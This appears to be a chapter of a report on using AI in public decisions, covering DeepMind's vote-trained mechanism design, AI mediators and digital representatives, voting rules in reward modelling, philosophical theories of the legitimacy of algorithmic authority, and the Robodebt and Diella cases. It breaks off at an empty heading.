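Designers can train a system to find a rule that people will vote for, instead of choosing weights. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this at DeepMind with a game about sharing money, described in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a referee divides it among them. One "head" player gets 10 coins a round, and three "tail" players each get the same amount, from 2 to 10. If the referee divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so selfish players contribute nothing, even though each coin contributed gains the group 0.6.

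The researchers compared three standard ways of dividing the fund. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs, so the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
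| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player finishes the round with 8.9 coins, fewer than the 10 they could have kept. In an experiment with 756 people, tail players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but head players did not increase their contributions.

To search for a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues repeated four steps:

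1. They trained neural networks to imitate people, using roughly 4,000 records from pilot games. Each network predicted how much a player would contribute next.
2. They gave these simulated players a way to vote. In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, so a simulated player usually voted for the referee that gave it more on this measure.
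3. A reinforcement learning system adjusted its rule for dividing the fund to win more simulated votes.
4. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival, then voted on which to play again. Their games provided data for better simulated players.

The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, since it rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half, which discouraged free riding. It won a majority of votes against every rival rule.

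| Rival | Number of voters | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained with purely selfish simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large share of the few coins they had. The AI's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, where tail players had 2 or 4 coins each, the AI got only 47 percent of the vote against that rule, a result not reliably different from a tie.

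The AI rule trained with selfish players lost because, in unequal groups, it paid mainly the three tail players, who could outvote the richer head player. The head player then stopped contributing, and everyone had less to share. The popular rule therefore had to keep the head player contributing. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have had this protection. For example, poor drivers with no other way to get to work will keep paying a toll that the majority likes.

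Koster and colleagues accept that training a system to win votes could let a majority dominate a minority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect them now. Somebody would then have to choose those protections. The danger was smaller in their game because the poorer players were never outnumbered.

The votes also fall short of informed consent. Players learned how each referee behaved only by playing ten rounds, and they didn't know that one was an AI system. They voted on which game to play for a few more rounds, with total pay of up to £8. All of them came from crowdsourcing sites in Britain and the United States. They were also made rich or poor at random, and people might vote differently about taxes on money they had worked for. The researchers rejected "AI government" and described their method as a way to design policies that elected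 representatives could then consider.

A follow-up, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), removed the need for known rivals during training. People played two games under the same AI rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play, but the system learned enough from these votes to beat a strong rival with new players.

### Managing a shared resource

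In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the AI system maximises the players' total earnings instead of their votes. Total earnings are a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, with everyone's money counting equally.

The game resembles managing a fishery. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units, and each round a planner gives some of them to four players. The players keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent as it goes back into the pool. If the pool runs out, the game ends. Equal shares encouraged free riding, and the pool often ran out. Shares proportional to each player's last return kept the pool going longer, but anyone who returned nothing once could never take part again.

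The AI planner produced about 150 percent more total earnings than the best simple rule, with much less inequality than under proportional shares. It excluded players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this last feature. With R units in the pool, a player's share is

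w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (proportional share), where w = (R/200)²².

When the pool is three-quarters full, w is about 0.002 and the shares are almost purely proportional. At 95 percent full, w is 0.32, and when the pool is full, everyone gets the same share.

The simple rule matched the first AI planner on total earnings. A retrained planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but also more inequality. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, since the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the AI's objective. Even so, the choice between the retrained planner and the simple rule depends on whether the designer wants to maximise earnings or approval.

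### AI systems that draft statements or cast votes

Residents might disagree less after discussing a policy. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, helps groups find a statement that most members can support. One language model writes candidate statements from participants' opinions, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse each one. Participants criticise the result, and the system revises it. The study involved 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

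*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones tended to give minorities more weight. That may be a good way to treat a minority, but the designers should be able to explain why the system does it.

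*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes two objections. Volpe argues that treating consensus as the goal may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of optimisation target, training data and aggregation method already implies a view of what deliberation is for. In practice, a statement that people agree on may also be too vague for an optimiser to use. Nearly everyone might endorse "road charges should be fair to people on low incomes", but that would not specify how much to charge them.

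Other researchers want AI systems to take part on people's behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for individuals in a group seeking consensus. They define a good representative as one that leads to the same group outcome as the person would have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds "digital twins" of citizens and tests whether they can predict a person's views on proposals the person never rated. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives.

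Digital twins could give the council far more detail than an election, because they could compare hundreds of toll plans that no resident would have time to read. But their mistakes could change the result. Suppose 52 percent of residents favour a new plan. If each twin has a 20 percent chance of getting its owner's view wrong, whatever that view is, about 51 percent of the twins will favour the plan, and in a large city it will almost certainly still win. If the twins instead mistake one supporter in ten for an opponent and make no other errors, support falls to 47 percent and the plan loses. Twins built on the same language model could easily share such a bias.

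A representative could also be accurate about what people say they want and still serve them badly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge AI representatives by how well they reproduce people's stated preferences. Political theorists call a representative who follows those preferences a delegate, which is a narrower sense of the word than this report uses elsewhere. A trustee instead acts in people's interests, even when they would vote otherwise. If a resident dislikes a toll that would improve her child's asthma, a trustee might support it anyway. But if the trustee is wrong about her interests, she can no longer correct the mistake with her own vote.

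*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) trained voting agents on data from Aarau in Switzerland and Toulouse in France, where residents had voted on how to spend public money. By the paper's measures, the agents' votes led to more satisfaction and a fairer distribution of it than the residents' real votes. The residents did not say whether they would have accepted the new results. Even with good representatives, an election still needs a counting rule, and the paper ran its elections under two different ones.

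### Choosing how to combine preferences

Conitzer and colleagues propose that AI developers choose such rules deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The method assumes that everyone's comparisons reflect one true standard plus some noise, so it treats real disagreement as error.

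They want developers to justify whom they ask, what they ask and how they combine the replies. Developers have often recruited evaluators through crowdsourcing sites, but they could instead select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives. The system also need not give everyone the same answer, since some voting rules pick several options that together reflect the range of opinion. This could work for a chatbot asked about a controversial issue, but not for setting a road toll, because a road can have only one toll at a time.

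*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers who train a reward model in the standard way are already using an approximation of a voting rule, the Borda count. The model gives each answer a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate against the alternatives. The highest score therefore goes to the answer that wins most often on average, which is the Borda winner. The result is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

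With the 23 residents, this method would choose the per-mile charge. Many developers first replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Each of the three road charges wins one contest, so the result would be a three-way tie.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose a vendor submits a second version of the rush-hour charge that everyone ranks just below the original. With four plans, first place is now worth three points. The rush-hour charge gets 47 points and the per-mile charge 35, so the rush-hour charge now wins, although nobody's ranking of the original plans has changed. Social choice theory can help people find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

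Choosing a voting rule is a political decision. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. Supporters see this as compromise, while critics complain that it rewards blandness. Deciding who gets a vote is also political, because a policy such as a toll also affects people in the next town and children too young to fill in a ballot.

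Letting residents vote on the rule doesn't solve the problem, because that vote needs a rule too. Elected councillors could reasonably choose the rule, as legislatures do for elections, provided they adopt it before residents vote. They could test several rules on invented ballots to learn what kind of plan each tends to favour. If they waited until they had seen the 23 ballots, they would in effect be choosing the plan themselves.

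## Can a decision made by a machine be legitimate?

Suppose that councillors adopt a voting rule, residents use it to choose a charging plan, and one morning the optimiser uses that plan to set a $9 toll. A driver can complain that $9 is too much, but she can also ask what gives anyone the right to charge her at all. A traffic engineer might know the best toll for that hour, but this doesn't give him the right to collect it. Most people would say that drivers have to pay a toll set by an elected council, even a foolish one, until voters or a court change it.

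Political philosophers call this right to decide legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise, efficiency or public approval. They also think the question of legitimacy comes before the question of fairness. Anyone who debates whether a toll program treats two neighbourhoods equally, for example, has already accepted that somebody may charge both.

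### Results, procedure and participation

Theories of legitimacy differ over whether the right to decide comes from results, procedure or participation. Political scientists call these output, throughput and input legitimacy. Road tolls, for example, have output legitimacy if they keep traffic moving, throughput legitimacy if the rules are public, apply to everyone alike and let drivers appeal, and input legitimacy if the people who pay had a say, usually by electing the council.

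Danaher points out in *The Threat of Algocracy* that basing legitimacy on results alone or procedure alone leads to strange conclusions. If only results counted, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure counted, nobody could criticise a respectful process that predictably led to disaster. Danaher therefore prefers a mixed view, in which good results can make up for some weakness in procedure and vice versa.

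An optimiser can plausibly improve results, and the consistency of a fixed rule is a procedural strength, but it is weak on participation. The dispute over machine authority is largely about whether better results and consistent procedure can make up for weak participation.

### Authority as a service

The best argument for machine authority comes from a philosopher who wasn't writing about machines. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that authority is justified by what it does for the people who obey it. With a condition that he spelled out more fully later, the argument runs:

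1. People have reasons to act in certain ways, whether or not anyone orders them to.
2. A person would act on those reasons better by following an authority's directives than by working out what to do herself.
3. In the matter at hand, acting well is more important than deciding for herself.
4. The directives therefore bind her.

Nothing here requires the authority to be human. For example, a program might change a motorway's speed limit to suit the traffic. Drivers want to arrive quickly and unhurt, but they can't see the queue forming two miles ahead, so obeying the limit serves their own aims better than ignoring it.

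Raz also held that a directive should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Suppose a driver using her own judgement picks a suitable speed on 60 percent of journeys, while the sign is right on 90 percent. If she overrules the sign on a random third of her journeys, she will be right on only 80 percent. She does better to overrule it only when she sees something that its sensors can't detect, such as a ladder in the road.

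A program has this kind of authority only where it has an advantage over the person deciding, so it can bind a commuter without binding a traffic engineer whose expertise exceeds the program's. It also lacks authority where the third premise fails. For example, a program might predict which spouse would make someone happiest, but most people would think it more important to choose for themselves.

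Tolls fit the argument less well than speed limits. A $9 toll may do nothing for the driver who pays it, because the benefit goes to everybody else on the road. Raz can answer that the driver's reasons include moral ones, such as a reason to bear a fair share of the cost of congestion, and that the toll helps her act on it. But residents disagree about what counts as a fair share for a poor driver. Until someone settles what her reasons are, nobody can show that a program tracks them better than she does.

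### A technocracy with human goals

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, tries to get round this difficulty by leaving the goals to people. He defends a system in which AI makes and carries out policy, on three premises:

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. Governments should implement the policies that come out best.
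3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas, such as engineering and complex economic questions.

The third premise is an assumption about the future. Sætra doesn't believe that the AI of 2020 could run such a system, and he says his argument is void if the premise proves false. He sets technical doubts aside by imagining a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. The question is whether the society should use it.

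Sætra thinks so, and he answers five political objections.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied | Few people take part in policymaking now, and a politics about basic values would be easier to join |
| People won't see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it | Everyone would have an equal say on goals, and citizens could help to design the algorithms |
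| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
| AI is not transparent, so people can't fully control it | People can judge policies by their effects, as politicians already do with expert advice |
| Nobody is clearly accountable for a machine's decisions | A human oversight council or the system's makers could answer for them |

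His reply about participation has some practical support. He cites WeBuildAI, a project where people affected by a food-donation service helped design the algorithm that allocates its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and people thought its decisions were fairer.

The reply about brakes shows that the objection is too broad, but a narrower version remains. Someone might reasonably accept brake assistance, which helps a driver do what she has already decided to do, but want a human to make decisions like a toll program's, which make some people pay so that others can travel faster.

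Sætra argues that an AI system is transparent as long as nobody hides anything, even if people struggle to follow it. By that standard, a council could satisfy its critics by publishing a billion numerical settings that no resident could use. He argues more convincingly that people can judge a system by its results. This works for average speeds, which anyone can measure, but less well for aims that nobody has measured. On accountability, voters can't remove a manufacturer from office, although a court can make it pay compensation.

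Sætra's defence holds only if people keep democratic control of society's goals and can supervise the system and replace it if it fails. He mentions the early months of Covid-19, when models trained on normal behaviour suddenly went wrong. He calls his defence shallow partly because it sets aside bias, privacy and individual freedom.

Much therefore depends on how cleanly a society can separate its goals from the policies that serve them. Debelle and Fischer's division between goals and instruments had the same problem with the weights. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, but returning more of them to voters leaves less for the technocracy to decide. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that politics should be seen as optimisation at all. They argue that no established science can determine what a society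 should optimise, and that any single measure grossly oversimplifies it.

Sætra also remarks that if humans had not made the box, no group would have special reason to object to its rule. But companies and individuals make real AI systems, and he concedes that putting AI in power in a sense puts its makers in power. According to the University of Oslo, he has since suggested that anyone who thinks human involvement in politics matters may need new and stronger arguments for it.

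### Knowing better and being in charge

One such argument was already available. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund considers why those who know most about politics should not simply rule, an arrangement he calls epistocracy. Danaher sets out the reasoning that Estlund wants to resist:

1. There are better and worse political decisions, whatever procedure produces them.
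2. Some people are better than others at telling which is which.
3. If those people hold power, decisions are more likely to be legitimate.
4. Legitimacy therefore favours giving them power.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two premises, but he rejects the step from knowing better to having a right to rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He replies, in effect, that the expert may be right, but being right does not make someone the boss.

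On his account, nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by the well educated fails this test. In many countries graduates are richer and whiter than the population as a whole, and a reasonable person could suspect them of biases that nobody has yet identified, even if education improves their judgement. A resident could suspect an optimiser of such biases too, because its training data come from people and its makers chose its objective. Its record may not reassure her if the experts who built it also decided what counted as success.

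Estlund argues that democratic procedures get their authority from being fair and also tending to produce better decisions than chance would. He thinks fairness alone is not enough, because tossing a coin is fair too. But in his theory, good results are not enough to give authority to a ruler whom reasonable people have grounds to reject.

Raz's defenders can reply that his argument never gave authority to every expert. An authority has to help people act on their own reasons, and knowing more than they do isn't enough to do that. But the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that even giving this help may not be enough to create authority. Someone might save for retirement much more successfully by obeying a brilliant financial adviser. She would be foolish to ignore the adviser, but she doesn't seem to wrong anyone by doing so. Drivers who refuse to pay a lawful toll, by contrast, do seem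 to break an obligation, and the benefit of obeying doesn't explain to whom they owe it.

The council's arrangement avoids the simplest form of Estlund's objection. Drivers have to pay because an elected council told them to, not because the optimiser is clever. The council uses the optimiser to work out the amount. This defence depends on how much the council understood and decided when it adopted the optimiser.

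### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's concern is that public bodies may adopt such programs one at a time, each for good reasons, until nobody can follow how they reach decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. His argument, published in 2016, is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
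2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar items together, but Amazon let an algorithm assign each item to whatever space was free, which wasted less space and moved stock faster. Workers understood the purpose, but they could no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that the same could happen to public decisions, where people have more at stake.

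Danaher says that citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. Suppose a tax office uses an algorithm to pick people for audit, and taxpayers know only that it looks for likely evaders. In Danaher's view, the state can coerce people as moral equals only if they can examine and challenge the factors the algorithm uses, though they don't need every technical detail.

He expects this standard to be hard to meet, for three reasons. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. And each program interacts with many others, so understanding one may not be enough to explain the result.

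Danaher doesn't recommend removing the systems. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office recover money for public services, and they might be less prone than officials to unconscious prejudice, although they can also copy it. But he doesn't find a good way to live with them either. Human review, which the law requires in some places, may only shift power to the few experts able to do it. People can collect evidence by filming officials themselves, but this doesn't explain an algorithm. Drugs or implants that improve human thinking might make everyone as clever as today's cleverest people, but even those people can't follow these systems.

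Another of his proposals, to give every citizen a personal AI assistant that interprets the systems affecting them, has become much more practical since 2016. Danaher objected that someone else would have to build the assistant, and that people might simply do as it advised. He pointed to teams of humans and computers in chess, where strong players could do worse because they second-guessed the machine too often. An assistant could still help a driver see which factor raised her toll, but only if she could check its explanation, since otherwise she would be relying on two opaque systems instead of one.

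The second premise is too sweeping if it covers all algorithms. Anyone who can add and multiply can follow the council's three-weight formula, probably more easily than a committee's reasons. Danaher accepts that designers could build comprehensible systems but expects commercial interests and the pursuit of accuracy to work against this. His argument is best read as a warning about a trend, and it doesn't show that a particular toll program is illegitimate.

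### The publicity requirement

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives a more exact account of what people need to understand. He separates two things that many writers run together under the name of legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy means using power within proper limits, and authority means having the right to use it in the first place. The argument can be set out in four steps:

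1. Unless the stakes are overwhelming, new power over people is permissible only if it has good ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to someone with authority.
2. Proper procedure and authority both require publicity: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that they are present.
3. When officials use computer systems to exercise power, people can determine this only if the officials can explain how they decide.
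4. Those who exercise power through such systems must therefore be able to explain their decisions to the community.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Lazar argues that obeying every rule isn't enough to make secret power legitimate. In his example, a town decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. The constable can't prove his appointment, and she has no way to check it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed.

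He also compares authorising power to giving consent, which is valid only if people know what they are consenting to and can withdraw. A community that authorises power it can't observe similarly doesn't know what it has permitted or when to withdraw its permission.

The requirement is less demanding than it may sound. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to each person affected, and that explaining the system as a whole can be enough. When publicity would let people cheat, elected representatives can receive the explanation in private, as they do with military secrets. For a toll, the explanation would need to cover several points:

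- which rule the program applies, and which data it uses;
- whether it treats similar drivers alike, which officials can test by changing one detail of a case and running it again;
- whether a tiny change in the data would produce a very different toll;
- who chose each part of the system, and who authorised them to do so.

The last item is an audit trail that runs back to the voters. Lazar gives an example of what it can reveal. Governments exempt online platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so the platforms built algorithms to find it. Because removal is cheaper than a lawsuit, the algorithms remove too much. In effect, the platforms have rewritten copyright law without authorisation.

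### An opaque program and an unauthorised one

Two imaginary programs show where these theories differ. An elected council votes to adopt the opaque program, which meets every target but works in ways nobody can explain. A maintenance contractor switches on its own program, the unauthorised one, without asking the council. The unauthorised program sets excellent tolls, and its formula, weights and data are published in plain language.

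| Theory | Opaque program, adopted by vote | Explained program, authorised by nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Binding, if it helps drivers to act on their own reasons | Binding on the same condition |
| Sætra | Acceptable, if people set its goals and can replace it | Not acceptable, since people did not set its goals |
| Estlund | The vote could give it authority; its accuracy could not | No authority |
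| Danaher | Deficient, because people can't understand it | Deficient, because people can't take part |
| Lazar | Deficient, unless people can verify and trust it in other ways | No authority |

Raz's theory is the hardest to accept here, since it could oblige drivers to pay a contractor who seized control of the toll signs. His defenders might say that the contractor can't settle what drivers should do while the council claims the same power. That may be true in practice, but it means the contractor's lack of a mandate matters only because it makes the contractor less effective. The other four theories handle the case better because they base legitimacy on who set the goals or gave permission.

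The opaque program is harder to judge. Many people would take a drug that works over one that doctors can explain, so one could object that a program need not be explainable either. Lazar answers that opacity is excusable in medicine because doctors can test a drug in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover.

A toll program has some of these features for some of its aims. A council can alternate weekly between the program and the old timetable and measure speeds. It can't test in the same way whether the program treats poor drivers fairly, because there is no correct answer to compare the toll with until somebody chooses one. An "opaque but accurate" system is therefore possible only where people agree on what accuracy means. The council could accept an opaque traffic forecast while insisting that the weights be few, public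 and chosen by the council. It would also have to end any revenue share that biases the vendor.

Lazar has a further objection, which applies even if the results are superb. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to prosper is less in charge of her life than a person who makes the same choices and understands why. He thinks the same is true of a community that acts on reasons it can't examine. This won't persuade people who care only about results, but Lazar argues that most of them wouldn't accept a wise and kindly dictator either.

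### Whether human officials do any better

Critics of these standards complain that human officials would fail them too. Psychologists have found that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and few voters could explain how a finance ministry forecasts tax revenue. Sætra uses this comparison to argue that if politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, an AI system that does the same job better is an improvement.

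Danaher replies that an existing fault is no reason to accept a worse one. Lazar's answer is more useful because it changes what an explanation has to contain. An official needs to show which rules she followed, what evidence she had, whether she treated like cases alike and who appointed her, but she doesn't need to reveal what went on in her head. Human institutions can usually do this, and Lazar thinks computer systems can too, if people insist on it.

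On some of these points a program could be easier to examine than an officer. Investigators can rerun it with a different postcode and see whether the toll changes, whereas an officer who hears the same case twice will remember the first hearing. The officer's advantage is being appointed through a chain that starts with voters. Voters elect a council, the council hires a manager and the manager hires the officer. Engineers at a software firm may make equally important choices from outside that chain.

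Stone and Mittelstadt build their account on this difference. They assume that a body with an existing legitimate power does not need fresh authorisation just to use a computer. It does need it when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes the power itself. They cite the risk scores that some American judges consult before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. The firm that designed the scores gained influence over those decisions, though no law had given it a judge's authority. Lazar adds that the head of such a firm can affect dozens of jurisdictions at once, as no single official could before, by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

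Consent can't easily make these decisions legitimate. A driver who takes the toll road has in some sense agreed to pay, but Lazar points out that consent counts only where people have a reasonable alternative. Someone whose only way to work runs through the toll zone doesn't have one. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fail a consent test because people neither understand them nor choose to deal with them. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful, though cautious, about democratic authorisation.

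### What citizens think

Whether a system is legitimate is a separate question from whether people believe it is, but belief matters in practice because people comply more readily with authorities they accept. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses social media as a warning. The platforms gave far more people a chance to publish, but a large part of the public came to resent the few firms that decide who gets heard.

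Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested the three sources of legitimacy in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020). In a preregistered online experiment with 572 participants, they compared decisions by EU politicians alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Participants judged how open the arrangement was to citizens, how good its process was and how good its results were.

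| Source of legitimacy | How participants judged the arrangements |
|---|---|
| Participation | Politicians alone came out best |
| Procedure | No difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |
| Results | No difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |

Participants tended to see the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. Adding AI to politicians' decision-making neither improved nor worsened participants' views of the procedure or results. It did make the arrangement look less open to citizens, although the same elected politicians were still involved.

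Opinion surveys are less consistent. *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by IE University in Spain, found that 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Respondents could favour this because they were fed up with politicians, without having thought about who would program the algorithm.

Attitudes to the current government seem to affect answers elsewhere too. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* surveyed about 700 Israelis during the crisis over their government's planned judicial reform. People on the left were more favourable to AI in government than people on the right. But the right was in power and the left was protesting against it, so the result may show how people feel about AI when their opponents govern. In both camps, people who thought this use of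 AI was legitimate were more likely to support it.

All this evidence is a few years old. The two European studies predate the spread of chatbots, and participants were reacting to descriptions of systems they had never lived under. Experience could change their views in either direction.

Even perfect polling would not settle whether a system has the right to decide. Investors and customers thought well of Enron until its fraud came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect public opinion to be especially unreliable about automated systems, because computers look objective, firms keep the details secret, and people stop questioning anything they use every day. If drivers accept the toll program in ten years, it may be mostly because they have got used to it.

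### Proposed conditions for delegating

Several writers have tried to turn these arguments into requirements. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020) applies a rule from software design, which separates the choice of what a system should do from the machinery that does it. On this view, AI may help run the machinery of government but has no legitimate role in defining policy. The rule is easy to remember, but the machinery can contain many policy choices that are hard to see, as a toll formula shows.

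Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) proposes five conditions. They concern people who let an AI assistant book their travel or manage their money, but a council could adapt them.

| Condition | What it asks for | What it could mean for a toll |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user knowingly delegates the task and can revoke it | The council votes on the program and can cancel it |
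| Bounded scope | Clear limits on what the system may do alone | A maximum toll, and no new charges without a vote |
| Intelligible oversight | The user can reconstruct what the system did and why | Staff can say which factors raised Tuesday's toll |
| Contestability | The user can interrupt, revise or refuse | Drivers can appeal, and councillors can suspend the program |
| Preserved capacities | The user stays able to supervise and judge | Some staff still know how to price a road |

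The adaptation isn't straightforward, because a travel assistant acts for the owner who authorised it, while a toll program authorised by a council acts on everybody, including residents who voted against it and drivers from the next town who had no vote. Revoking that authority is also harder for drivers, since a single driver can't switch the program off. The council and its program could therefore meet all these conditions even if drivers had no standing.

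Abiri's three principles are closer to what drivers need. Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, so that the formula carries the council's name rather than the vendor's. Familiarity means giving reasons in a form people recognise, such as a short published rulebook and a record of every change to it. Contestation means someone impartial reviews disputed decisions within a published time limit.

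Abiri wants whoever takes that second look to be able to correct rules as well as individual outcomes. Suppose 300 drivers appeal because the program charged them the maximum toll while they were fleeing a wildfire. An appeals officer who can only grant refunds will refund all 300, and the program will charge the maximum again at the next fire. If the officer can also send the rule back to the council, councillors can vote to suspend tolls during evacuations.

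## What have governments handed over so far?

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to claw back welfare payments. Appeals corrected individual mistakes but left the scheme's faulty rule in place. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme used annual income from tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme flagged a mismatch between her reports and the tax records, and the government asked her to explain it. If she couldn't produce old payslips, the scheme averaged her annual income, calculated her benefits as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and billed her for money she had been entitled to.

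Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. The department didn't contest those rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish them. The averaging continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

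In Robodebt, people chose the averaging rule and a computer applied it to more cases than officials could have handled by hand. The system used no machine learning and did not search for a best answer. Of the four powers (advising, choosing, setting the weights and ending the arrangement), only choosing passed to the computer, and only in the narrow sense that a program calculated each debt. Recent schemes would hand over much more.

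### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as his minister for public procurement, the state's purchases from private firms. He promised tenders completely free of corruption, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). He argued that Albania is "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and that technology has no friends to favour. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in its public contracts is one of the main obstacles.

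The article also quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The public therefore heard both that a machine would decide who wins public contracts and that it would help the people who decide.

Before its promotion, Diella did more routine work. Enio Kaso heads AI work at AKSHI, the state agency that built the system with help from Microsoft and OpenAI's technology. He told the US radio station WBUR, in *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), that the agency launched a nameless assistant in late 2023 on e-Albania, a website offering more than 1,200 government services. Since April 2025 people have been able to ask it for a marriage or family certificate and get one with a digital seal within seconds. A video message in the avatar's voice, covered in November 2026 by 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton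 modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, claimed more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents. Issuing a certificate takes almost no discretion because a marriage, for example, is either in the register or not.

Kaso described plans that would hand over far more in procurement. The system would draft contract terms, propose which firms should be eligible to bid, and estimate the highest price the state should pay, using past contracts and tax and customs data. He stressed that responsibility would stay with the human who accepts a suggestion.

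These steps can determine who wins before anyone picks a winner. Suppose a town wants 20 school buses. If the terms require bidders to have delivered 100 buses in the past five years, and only one firm has, the award is a formality. Eligibility criteria in a tender can shape the outcome much as the weights in the council's toll formula do. An official who chooses the winner herself, but only from bidders that a program's criteria allow, may therefore have delegated most of the decision.

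### Has Diella decided a tender?

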